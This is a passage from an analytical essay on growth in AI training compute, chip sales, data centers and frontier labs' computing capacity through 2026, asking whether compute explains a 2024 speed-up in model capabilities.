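| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
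| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |

For 14 months, no model with a compute estimate exceeded Gemini Ultra's training compute. Grok 3 then used nine times as much. Both dates for the capability speed-up, April and September 2024, fall within those 14 months.

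OpenAI also didn't sustain its earlier growth in training compute with GPT-5. Each main GPT release had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to *Transformer*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have used about half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips for experiments and for serving users. A hundredfold increase every two years requires computing power to grow tenfold a year, which he called unrealistic. He didn't expect a 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run before 2027.

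OpenAI built one larger model, GPT-4.5, which was widely seen as a disappointment. You believes the company judged it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

The table's figure for GPT-4.5 is questionable. It seems to come from benchmark scores, a method that would underestimate the compute used to train a large model that performed worse than expected. Epoch AI's own note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as "next-generation" in scale, which is hard to reconcile with a sevenfold difference between them.

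Compute used in record training runs grew slightly more slowly after GPT-4 than before it. It grew about 4.5x per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then 24-fold in 2.3 years from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or about 4x per year. Neither rate is faster than the long-run trend.

GPT-4 ends the earlier period and starts the later one, so an error in its compute estimate moves the two growth rates in opposite directions. At the bottom of Epoch's interval for GPT-4 (8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP), growth would have accelerated from 3.3x to 5.8x per year. At the top (4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP), it would have slowed from 6x to 2.8x. Even the low estimate puts later growth below 8x per year, and the timing is wrong, because almost all the growth after GPT-4 came with Grok 3 in February 2025.

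### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

While the record for the largest training run stood, labs began using more compute for reinforcement learning. Pretraining had previously taken up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. For o1, OpenAI probably used less than 10% as much compute on reinforcement learning as it had on pretraining GPT-4o, the model o1 was likely based on. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark. Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering.

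Compute for this kind of training then grew about tenfold every three to five months, a huge acceleration at about the time capability growth sped up. But it started so small that it has barely affected total training compute. Adding 10% to a training run adds 0.04 OOM, or about three weeks of growth at 5x per year. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, it has doubled the total, adding 0.3 OOM. Producing the 1.85x capability speed-up would require an extra 0.6 OOM of compute growth every year, so this one-time doubling supplies half of what is needed for a single year.

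Total FLOP seems to be the wrong thing to count, since an operation used for reinforcement learning added far more capability than one used for pretraining. But that makes the speed-up look more like the result of a better method than of a larger compute budget. The fast growth also couldn't last. At ten times every few months, reinforcement learning compute goes from a tenth of pretraining compute to parity within months, and afterward it can only grow as fast as a lab's total computing power. By late 2025, Transformer was reporting that the costs of reinforcement learning and pretraining were becoming comparable.

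Newly published company data make the separation much clearer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. The post also gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the numbers, including these for OpenAI:

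| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar but smaller gain, with equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.5. These models advanced the frontier during the 2024 break, so bigger pretraining runs are a poor explanation for the break.

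### Under 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote the same day that many of them used far less, according to 机器之心. The count includes reinforcement learning. California and New York use 10²⁶ as a threshold in their frontier AI laws, which is probably why Anthropic chose that number as its upper bound.

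A model released in mid-2026 at the ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would have used 4.8 times as much compute as GPT-4, which was released 3.3 years earlier. Compute therefore grew by at most about 1.6x per year (0.2 orders of magnitude), compared with 0.7 orders of magnitude on a trend of 5x per year. Using the lowest plausible figure for GPT-4 raises that limit to only 2.1x per year.

"Most" allows exceptions, and those may be the models that matter most. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶. Opus 4.5 to 4.8 would then be among the models below that threshold. Some of the smaller models may also have been trained on the output of a larger one, whose training compute isn't included in their totals.

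Nesov had previously guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 series and now suggests about a quarter of that. He halved his hardware guess, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The estimate halved again because he now thinks Anthropic trained in a 16-bit number format instead of an 8-bit one, and an H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second. The same chips running for the same time can therefore produce two different FLOP counts, which makes comparisons between labs or between years ambiguous.

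Overestimates that grow over time also inflate the measured growth rate. If public estimates were accurate in 2020 but had drifted to four times too high by 2026, a measured growth rate of 5x per year would mean a true rate of 4x. The actual bias in Epoch's trend is probably smaller, since its top five includes models with better evidence, such as Grok 3. But Epoch's latest figure predates the disclosure by a month, and any correction would most likely lower it.

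Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its research. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A lab's total compute can therefore grow quickly while its individual training runs hardly grow.

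Pretraining progress seems to have sped up in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in mid-2024, stayed there until early 2025, and then dropped to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capability scores. Loss falls with more compute but also with better data and algorithms, so these curves can't separate the effect of compute from the others. The 2026 speedup also came too late to explain a break in 2024.

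In an early reaction, backslashN called the news really bad for proposed international agreements to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon fit on clusters too small to monitor. Nesov was less sure. He guessed that the newest pretraining methods cut the compute needed to about a third, so if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

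### The largest run and the best model

GPT-4 had both the most training compute and the highest capability score when it came out, so it didn't matter whether a researcher defined the frontier by compute or by capability. By late 2026 the choice matters a great deal, because different models lead on the two measures. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, but Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it reached 174 in November 2026.

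| Frontier, starting from GPT-4 | Compute growth per year |
|---|---|
| Largest known run (Grok 4, July 2025) | 4x |
| Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP (mid-2026) | At most 1.6x |
| Fable 5, if it used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (June 2026) | 2.3x |

The last row is based on Nesov's conjecture, so it shows only what a large exception to Anthropic's statement would imply. Fable 5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match 5x annual growth since GPT-4, and more than 10²⁸ FLOP to match 8x.

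Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4. If the resulting model came out in mid-2027, training compute would still have grown less than 3x per year since GPT-4.

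## AI chip sales and installed computing power

The supply of AI chips could have grown faster after 2022 even though the computing power used in the largest training runs did not, because the chips do much more than train the largest models. The fullest public record of that supply is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold each quarter. It covers sales to all buyers, including the many that don't train frontier models.

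### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Chip designers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch works backward from money. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price:

chips sold = revenue × the model's share of revenue / price per chip

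Epoch estimates that by October 2025 Nvidia had earned about $126 billion from Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100. At roughly $30,000 each, that is 4.2 million chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the total at 4 million, excluding China. For Blackwell, the next generation, Epoch's model gives 2.5 million chips, and Huang's figure was 3 million.

Errors of this size matter little when sales are growing several-fold a year, unless the errors change over time. Epoch is least sure of H100 prices in 2023, when buyers faced a shortage, but Nvidia's growth that year stays above 4x even at the prices within Epoch's ranges that reduce it most.

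Epoch has less evidence for the other designers. It estimates the number of Google's chips, called TPUs, by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom, which supplies them, by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It is least confident about Amazon's chips.

To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number sold. An A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as 0.32 of an H100, and a B300, the stronger version of Blackwell, counts as 2.5.

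A chip's performance on real workloads depends on memory, software and the links between chips as well as peak speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year by that measure, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. No similar series exists for the years before ChatGPT, so the index can't show whether growth has accelerated since then.

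The growth estimate also depends on the number format. In Epoch's separate study of chip prices, a B300 counts as almost four H100s, presumably because that study uses the chip's speed on 4-bit numbers. With that conversion, the computing power Nvidia sold per quarter would have grown about 3.2x during 2025, instead of 2.4x with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure is probably the better guide to training, since Epoch understands that the major labs now widely train in 8-bit formats.

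### Missing chips and idle chips

The database starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. This makes growth in the total look faster than it was, because a designer's chips seem to appear from nowhere when its record begins. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal, on the grounds that the late entrants accounted for less than 10% of production as of early 2024. That is true of the cumulative total in its table. But the trend uses quarterly sales, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei supplied about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. (Epoch's later price data cut spending on Amazon's main chip in that quarter from $500 million to $60 million, which would bring the share below a fifth.)

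Chips also go into use some time after they are sold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. The range reflects a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use. A constant delay shifts the whole curve later without changing its slope, so it affects the date of an acceleration more than its size.

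### The surge of 2023

Nvidia's sales data are the best for dating the surge because they start before ChatGPT's release and don't add other companies' sales partway through. The table sums Epoch's estimates of those sales, in thousands of H100-equivalents. The first figure is scaled up from two months of data, and the 2025 figures come from converting Epoch's spending estimates back into chip numbers.

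| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q4 growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 | 71 | 74 | 77 | |
| 2023 | 92 | 212 | 343 | 450 | 5.8x |
| 2024 | 571 | 682 | 832 | 1,240 | 2.8x |
| 2025 | 1,700 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 2.4x |

AI chip sales made their biggest jump in the second quarter of 2023, when they more than doubled. The surge lasted only about three quarters, and by the fourth quarter sales were rising by about 30% a quarter, or 2.9x per year.

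Growth also slowed across the whole market. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. They see signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests the signs may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Meanwhile, Somala and You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, found that the computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled in one quarter of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%.

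Part of the 2023 surge was a rebound from a weak 2022, when Nvidia's sales of computing power rose only about 10% during the year. A100 sales roughly halved in the last quarter of 2022 as the H100 arrived, and Epoch notes that sales can dip at such changeovers. From the first quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, sales grew about 2.9x per year, well below 6x.

Data for the longer period are less detailed. Epoch AI estimates that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3x per year since 2019. Hopper chips made up 77% of the total when Epoch published that figure, so the estimate includes at least part of the surge after ChatGPT, and the earlier rate was probably a bit lower.

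Nvidia's own accounts confirm the pattern without any assumptions about prices. Its fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2023 nearly matches calendar 2022.

| Fiscal year | Compute revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.3 billion | |
| 2024 | $38.9 billion | 3.4x |
| 2025 | $102.3 billion | 2.6x |

Growth in Nvidia's AI sales later settled at around 1.7x per year, according to Epoch. The 2023 surge looks smaller in annual totals than in quarterly figures because annual totals combine the year's weak first months with its strong last ones.

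Before October 2026, Epoch's main figure was 3.3x per year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. This is consistent with the newer 2.5x because Epoch had fitted a single line to quarterly sales over the whole period, combining the surge with the slower growth that followed. One year of 6x and two years of 2.5x multiply to 37.5x, which averages 3.3x per year. The match is partly luck, since the fit also includes the flat year of 2022 and the designers that enter in 2024. Treating 3.3x as the current rate and comparing it with the earlier 2.3x would suggest a lasting acceleration.

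Epoch also presented the 3.3x figure as growth in total available computing capacity, although it came from a trend line fitted to sales. Capacity and sales grow at the same rate only if sales have grown at a steady rate for a long time.

### Better chips instead of more money

The computing power companies buy equals their spending multiplied by performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Its figure tracks the average across all chips sold each quarter, weighted by spending and adjusted for inflation.

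The gains were very uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year, since buyers were mostly getting the same H100 at a slightly lower price. It then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over. Adding up Epoch's quarterly spending estimates shows how this changed the sources of growth:

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1x | 1.6x |
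| Performance per dollar | 1.2x | 1.9x |
| Computing power bought | 3.8x | 3.1x |

(The last figure is higher than the 2.7x that Epoch reports in H100-equivalents, at least partly because the price study rates the B300 more highly.)

Measured in orders of magnitude, growth in spending fell by almost 60% between the two periods, but growth in computing power fell by only about 15%. Without better chips, growth in computing power would have slowed sharply in 2025. The average chip can't keep improving at that pace unless new generations keep arriving quickly, because the gains from Blackwell will end once most buyers have switched to it.

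Chip price-performance since 2023 appears to have kept to its long-run trend rather than accelerated, with a flat stretch followed by a steep one. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a system built around the B300, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is also 49% a year over nine years, though the calculation compares only two chips.

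The average also depends partly on who makes the chips. Google and Amazon pay close to the production cost for chips they design themselves, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears about 2.5 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's GB300. If Google's share of the market keeps growing, the average will rise even if no chip gets better.

### Packaging and memory

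Companies can buy only as many AI chips as suppliers can make. An AI chip combines processor dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins them into one unit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory limited production in 2025, not the supply of processor dies.

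Newer chips also need more of the scarce memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 has 141, and the B300 has about 100 more than its predecessor, the B200. Doubling memory output therefore can't support twice as many chips if each chip needs more memory.

The 2.5x growth rate is hard to read as a measure of demand because computing power was in short supply. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting chips had risen about 30% that year, whereas it should have fallen if buyers had lost interest. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Supply therefore seems to have limited growth, at least recently, and some of the extra spending may have gone toward higher prices.

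### The largest clusters and data centers

The largest computing clusters could grow faster than total chip sales if companies put more of their chips in one place. Large clusters matter most for training, where thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5x per year from 2019 to 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6x per year. Hardware costs grew 1.9x per year and power use 2.0x. The data cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the total, although they are less likely to omit the largest systems.

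The computing power of the record-holding data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x per year. Growth may have accelerated from the older rate of 2.5x, by about 30% when measured in orders of magnitude, but the difference is uncertain. Epoch AI fitted the newer trend to only ten record-holding observations, and when it simulated errors in their dates and sizes, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x. The two studies also count different things, since a data center may hold several separate clusters. Growth in power use has changed less. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, power use at the record site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x per year.

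Epoch starts its trend in August 2024 because the investment boom began to produce finished data centers then, almost two years after ChatGPT's release. The largest AI data center at that time was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million that summer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center in November. Epoch expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027 and expects growth to return to the trend around the start of 2028.

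These sites came too late to have caused the capability break. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 1, had only 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### How the surge spread through the installed stock

Developers use the chips they have accumulated, so the stock matters more for research than one quarter's sales. If sales S grow by a constant factor g each year, the stock at the end of a year is

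S / (1 − 1/g)

Nvidia sold about 0.29 million H100-equivalents in 2022. Suppose that g had been 2.3 until then, in line with the long-run estimate. The stock at the end of 2022 would have been about 0.52 million. Adding each later year's sales, with no allowance for retired chips, gives the following totals:

| Year | Sold (millions) | Growth in sales | Stock at year-end (millions) | Growth in stock |
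|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.29 | 2.3x (assumed) | 0.52 | 2.3x (assumed) |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 3.8x | 1.6 | 3.1x |
| 2024 | 3.3 | 3.0x | 4.9 | 3.1x |
| 2025 | 9.0 | 2.7x | 14 | 2.8x |
| 2026, if sales grow 2.5x | 22 | 2.5x | 36 | 2.6x |

Growth in annual AI chip sales peaked in 2023 and then fell every year. Installed computing power grew as fast in 2024 as in 2023, because sales were still very large compared with the small stock from before the surge. Its growth is now slowing toward the growth rate of sales. The size of the starting stock is uncertain, but it matters less each year. If the stock had been growing only 2x per year before 2023, it would still have grown 2.8x to 3.0x in each of the next three years.

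The supply of computing power accelerated after ChatGPT. Sales growth rose in early 2023 but was back below 3x per year by the end of that year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the installed stock grew about 1.4x to 1.6x as fast in 2023 and 2024 as before. That is less than the central estimate of 1.85x for the capability speed-up but within its interval of 1.3x to 3.1x. The stock's growth sped up about a year before capabilities did, which leaves time to install chips and train models on them.

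The faster growth has only partly lasted. Sales are now growing 2.5x per year, which in orders of magnitude is only about 10% faster than the old 2.3x trend. If that continues, the stock will eventually grow 2.5x per year too. By contrast, the capability index was still rising 14 points a year in late 2026. The worldwide total is also only a rough measure of the computing power available for building frontier models, since the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025.

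## Computing power held by the leading labs and what they use it for

A lab's largest training run uses only a small part of its chips, so its total computing power has to be measured separately. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had more than 200 times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4 (about 8,000 H100-equivalents). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Even if that estimate is several times too low, most of the new chips must have been used for something else.

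Labs use some of their chips to serve users and many to run experiments, which test ideas before a large training run. Estimates of training compute leave out these experiments because they count only the operations used to train the finished model. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Researchers find better algorithms through experiments, so more research compute could speed up progress even if the largest runs stayed the same size.

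### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only leading lab that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years. It gave the figures as electrical power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts them into chips.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 0.5 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 0.6 million |
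| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 0.9 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converts power capacity into numbers of chips. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, mostly on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that chips stay in the fleet for years and that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. It then divides the added power by what each kind of chip draws. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. A GB200, a Blackwell chip, draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much work, so a gigawatt of GB200s provides as much computing power as 1.2 million H100s.

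OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year, and better chips raised the growth in its computing power to about 4x per year. Computing power grew by an estimated 3.7x in 2024 and 4.5x in 2025, but the electrical power figures are too heavily rounded to show whether growth accelerated. If 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.6 anything from 0.55 to 0.65, electrical power could have grown by anywhere from 2.2x to 4.3x in 2024.

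Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing power from its reported cloud bills, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and typical rental prices. This gives 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, about 30% more than the estimate based on power figures, and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, close to the power-based estimate. With the higher 2024 figure, growth slowed from 4.9x in 2024 to a little over 3x in 2025, whereas the power figures show faster growth in 2025. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because they need fewer assumptions. Both methods support an average of about 4x per year.

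Other uncertainties affect the level more than the growth rate. OpenAI may have meant the power of whole facilities, including cooling, which would cut the 2025 total to just over one million. Epoch gives that a 10% chance. The total probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as 25%.

### The other four labs

Epoch has made similar estimates for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), though with much less to go on.

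| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 3.1x |
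| Sum | 1.47 million | 6.15 million | | 4.2x |

Anthropic's 5.7x growth is the highest rate and one of the least certain, because Epoch used different methods for the two years. It based the 2024 figure on Anthropic's reported cloud spending, and derived the 2025 figure from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. If the same ratio had applied to computing power, Anthropic's would have grown 3.5x.

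The bill may well understate Anthropic's computing power. Many of its chips are Amazon's and Google's own designs, which cost less than Nvidia's, and it may have added most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and Anthropic was renting many more chips elsewhere. The true growth rate is probably between the two figures.

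For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch starts with the chips the parent company owns and estimates how many the AI lab gets. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. The cloud half includes some use of DeepMind's models, and the other half supports advertising, search and other products as well as DeepMind. Epoch estimates that DeepMind gets 46% of Google's total in 2025, with a range from a third to two-thirds. For 2024 it uses 44%, which it describes as "a fairly unprincipled guess".

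DeepMind's growth of 3.8x mostly reflects growth in Google's chip stock, because the lab's assumed share of it hardly changes. Meta's 4.0x has the same weakness, although Epoch assumes that the lab's share rose from 45% to 52% as the company put more effort into frontier AI.

One line in Alphabet's accounts, "Alphabet-level activities", consists mainly of shared AI research and so relates more directly to DeepMind. These activities cost $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. That is growth of 1.1x in 2024 and 1.6x in 2025, both far below 3.8x, which suggests some caution about the 3.8x figure. The comparison is loose, however, because the line includes salaries and some legal and philanthropic costs, leaves out much of the cost of serving users, and would rise more slowly than computing power as chips got cheaper.

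SpaceXAI's figures are the most reliable of the four because nearly all its chips were in two data centers, Colossus 1 and 2, which the company has described in detail.

### Compute spending through 2026

Epoch's full set of estimates stops at the end of 2025, so spending is the best guide to what has happened since. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at 3x per year. Both rates are averages, and growth varies from year to year. The 2026 figures for Anthropic come from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

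| Year | OpenAI | Growth | Anthropic | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | | $0.43 billion | |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | | $2.5 billion | 5.8x |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | 2.4x | $6.8 billion | 2.7x |
| 2026 | $50 billion (planned) | 3.1x | $18.8 billion (nine months) | 4.3x on the same months of 2025 |

(The figures for 2024 and 2025 are press reports of cloud bills and may not cover exactly the same costs as Anthropic's figures for 2023 and 2026.)

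Spending at both companies grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth was about 1.3 times as fast at OpenAI, if the company keeps to its plan, and 1.5 times as fast at Anthropic. This acceleration came about two years too late to explain the capability speed-up of 2024. It is more relevant to Anthropic's recent progress, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

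Some of the extra money went toward higher prices. Sacra reports that Anthropic's margins fell in the third quarter mainly because of $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. In May Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A year of these payments is more than twice Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025. The deal moved existing chips from one leading lab to another, so it raised Anthropic's computing power without raising the total for the five labs.

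In the spring, some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI inferred that their electrical capacity would grow 2.5x to 3x in the year and that, with better chips, their computing power would again grow about 4x. If so, 2026 would be a third year of growth at roughly the same rate.

### Growth before 2023

None of these series starts early enough to show whether the labs' computing power began to grow faster after ChatGPT's launch. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI start in December 2023, 13 months later. The figures for Anthropic's spending and Alphabet's research line start in 2023, the year xAI was founded.

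OpenAI must have had at least the 8,000 H100-equivalents in GPT-4's training cluster before the model came out in March 2023, and it had about 103,000 at the end of that year. A growth rate can't be calculated from these two numbers without knowing how many other chips the company was already using.

Suppose again that capability scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, this time counting a lab's total compute. For growth of 4x per year (0.6 OOMs) to produce a 1.85x capability speed-up, the labs' computing power must have grown only about 2.1x per year before. For the smallest plausible speed-up, 1.3x, it must have grown 2.9x per year or less.

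The labs' computing power may have grown that slowly earlier. The installed stock of Nvidia chips grew about 2.3x per year over the longer period, and if the labs had only kept pace with it, their growth would later have sped up by a factor of about 1.7. But OpenAI was probably expanding faster than the Nvidia stock. Its training compute grew 4.5x per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If its training runs lengthened at the typical rate of 1.4x per year, the hardware used for them grew about 3.2x per year, which is above the 2.9x limit. Two training runs at one company are weak evidence about the labs' total computing power, but they make a large acceleration at OpenAI less likely.

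### Experiments, final runs and serving users

Labs use only part of their computing power to build better models, and that part can grow more slowly than the total. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, with about $8 billion, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, going to research and training. The research share was higher in 2024.

That shift slows the growth of research compute. If research took 70% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 50% in 2025, for example, then 4.5x growth in the total meant only 3.2x growth in research compute. Epoch gives no exact share for 2024, so the reduction could be smaller or larger than this. Research compute still clearly grew more slowly than the total, so the overall figure of 4x per year is a generous estimate of its growth.

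Anthropic devoted about 60% of its 2025 compute spending to research and development, according to Epoch AI estimates based on press reports. That was $4.1 billion, compared with $2.7 billion for everything else, mostly serving users.

OpenAI's computing fleet grew 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, while its training runs grew far less, so experiments probably absorbed much of the growth in its research computing budget.

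Anthropic has started to publish some of its own data. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that labs publicly track three things, including compute allocation. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's reason: compute is among the easiest inputs to verify, so it could matter in any agreement to slow development.

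The first numbers cover one week, July 13 to 20, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute, and work driven by AI itself about 12%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) notes Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% understates the effort involved. Because both percentages are shares of research and development compute, they don't show how Anthropic divides its chips between experiments, final runs and customers, and one week can't show a trend. If the company repeated the measurement and added that division, outsiders could track the growth of research compute at a leading lab without inferring it from electricity and cloud bills.

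### A growing share of the world's chips

The five labs' computing power grew about 4.2x in 2025 by Epoch AI's central estimates, while the world's installed stock grew about 3x, so the labs' share increased. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Epoch's later estimates for all five labs add up to 38% to 51%, depending on how many of the chips sold by then were already running.

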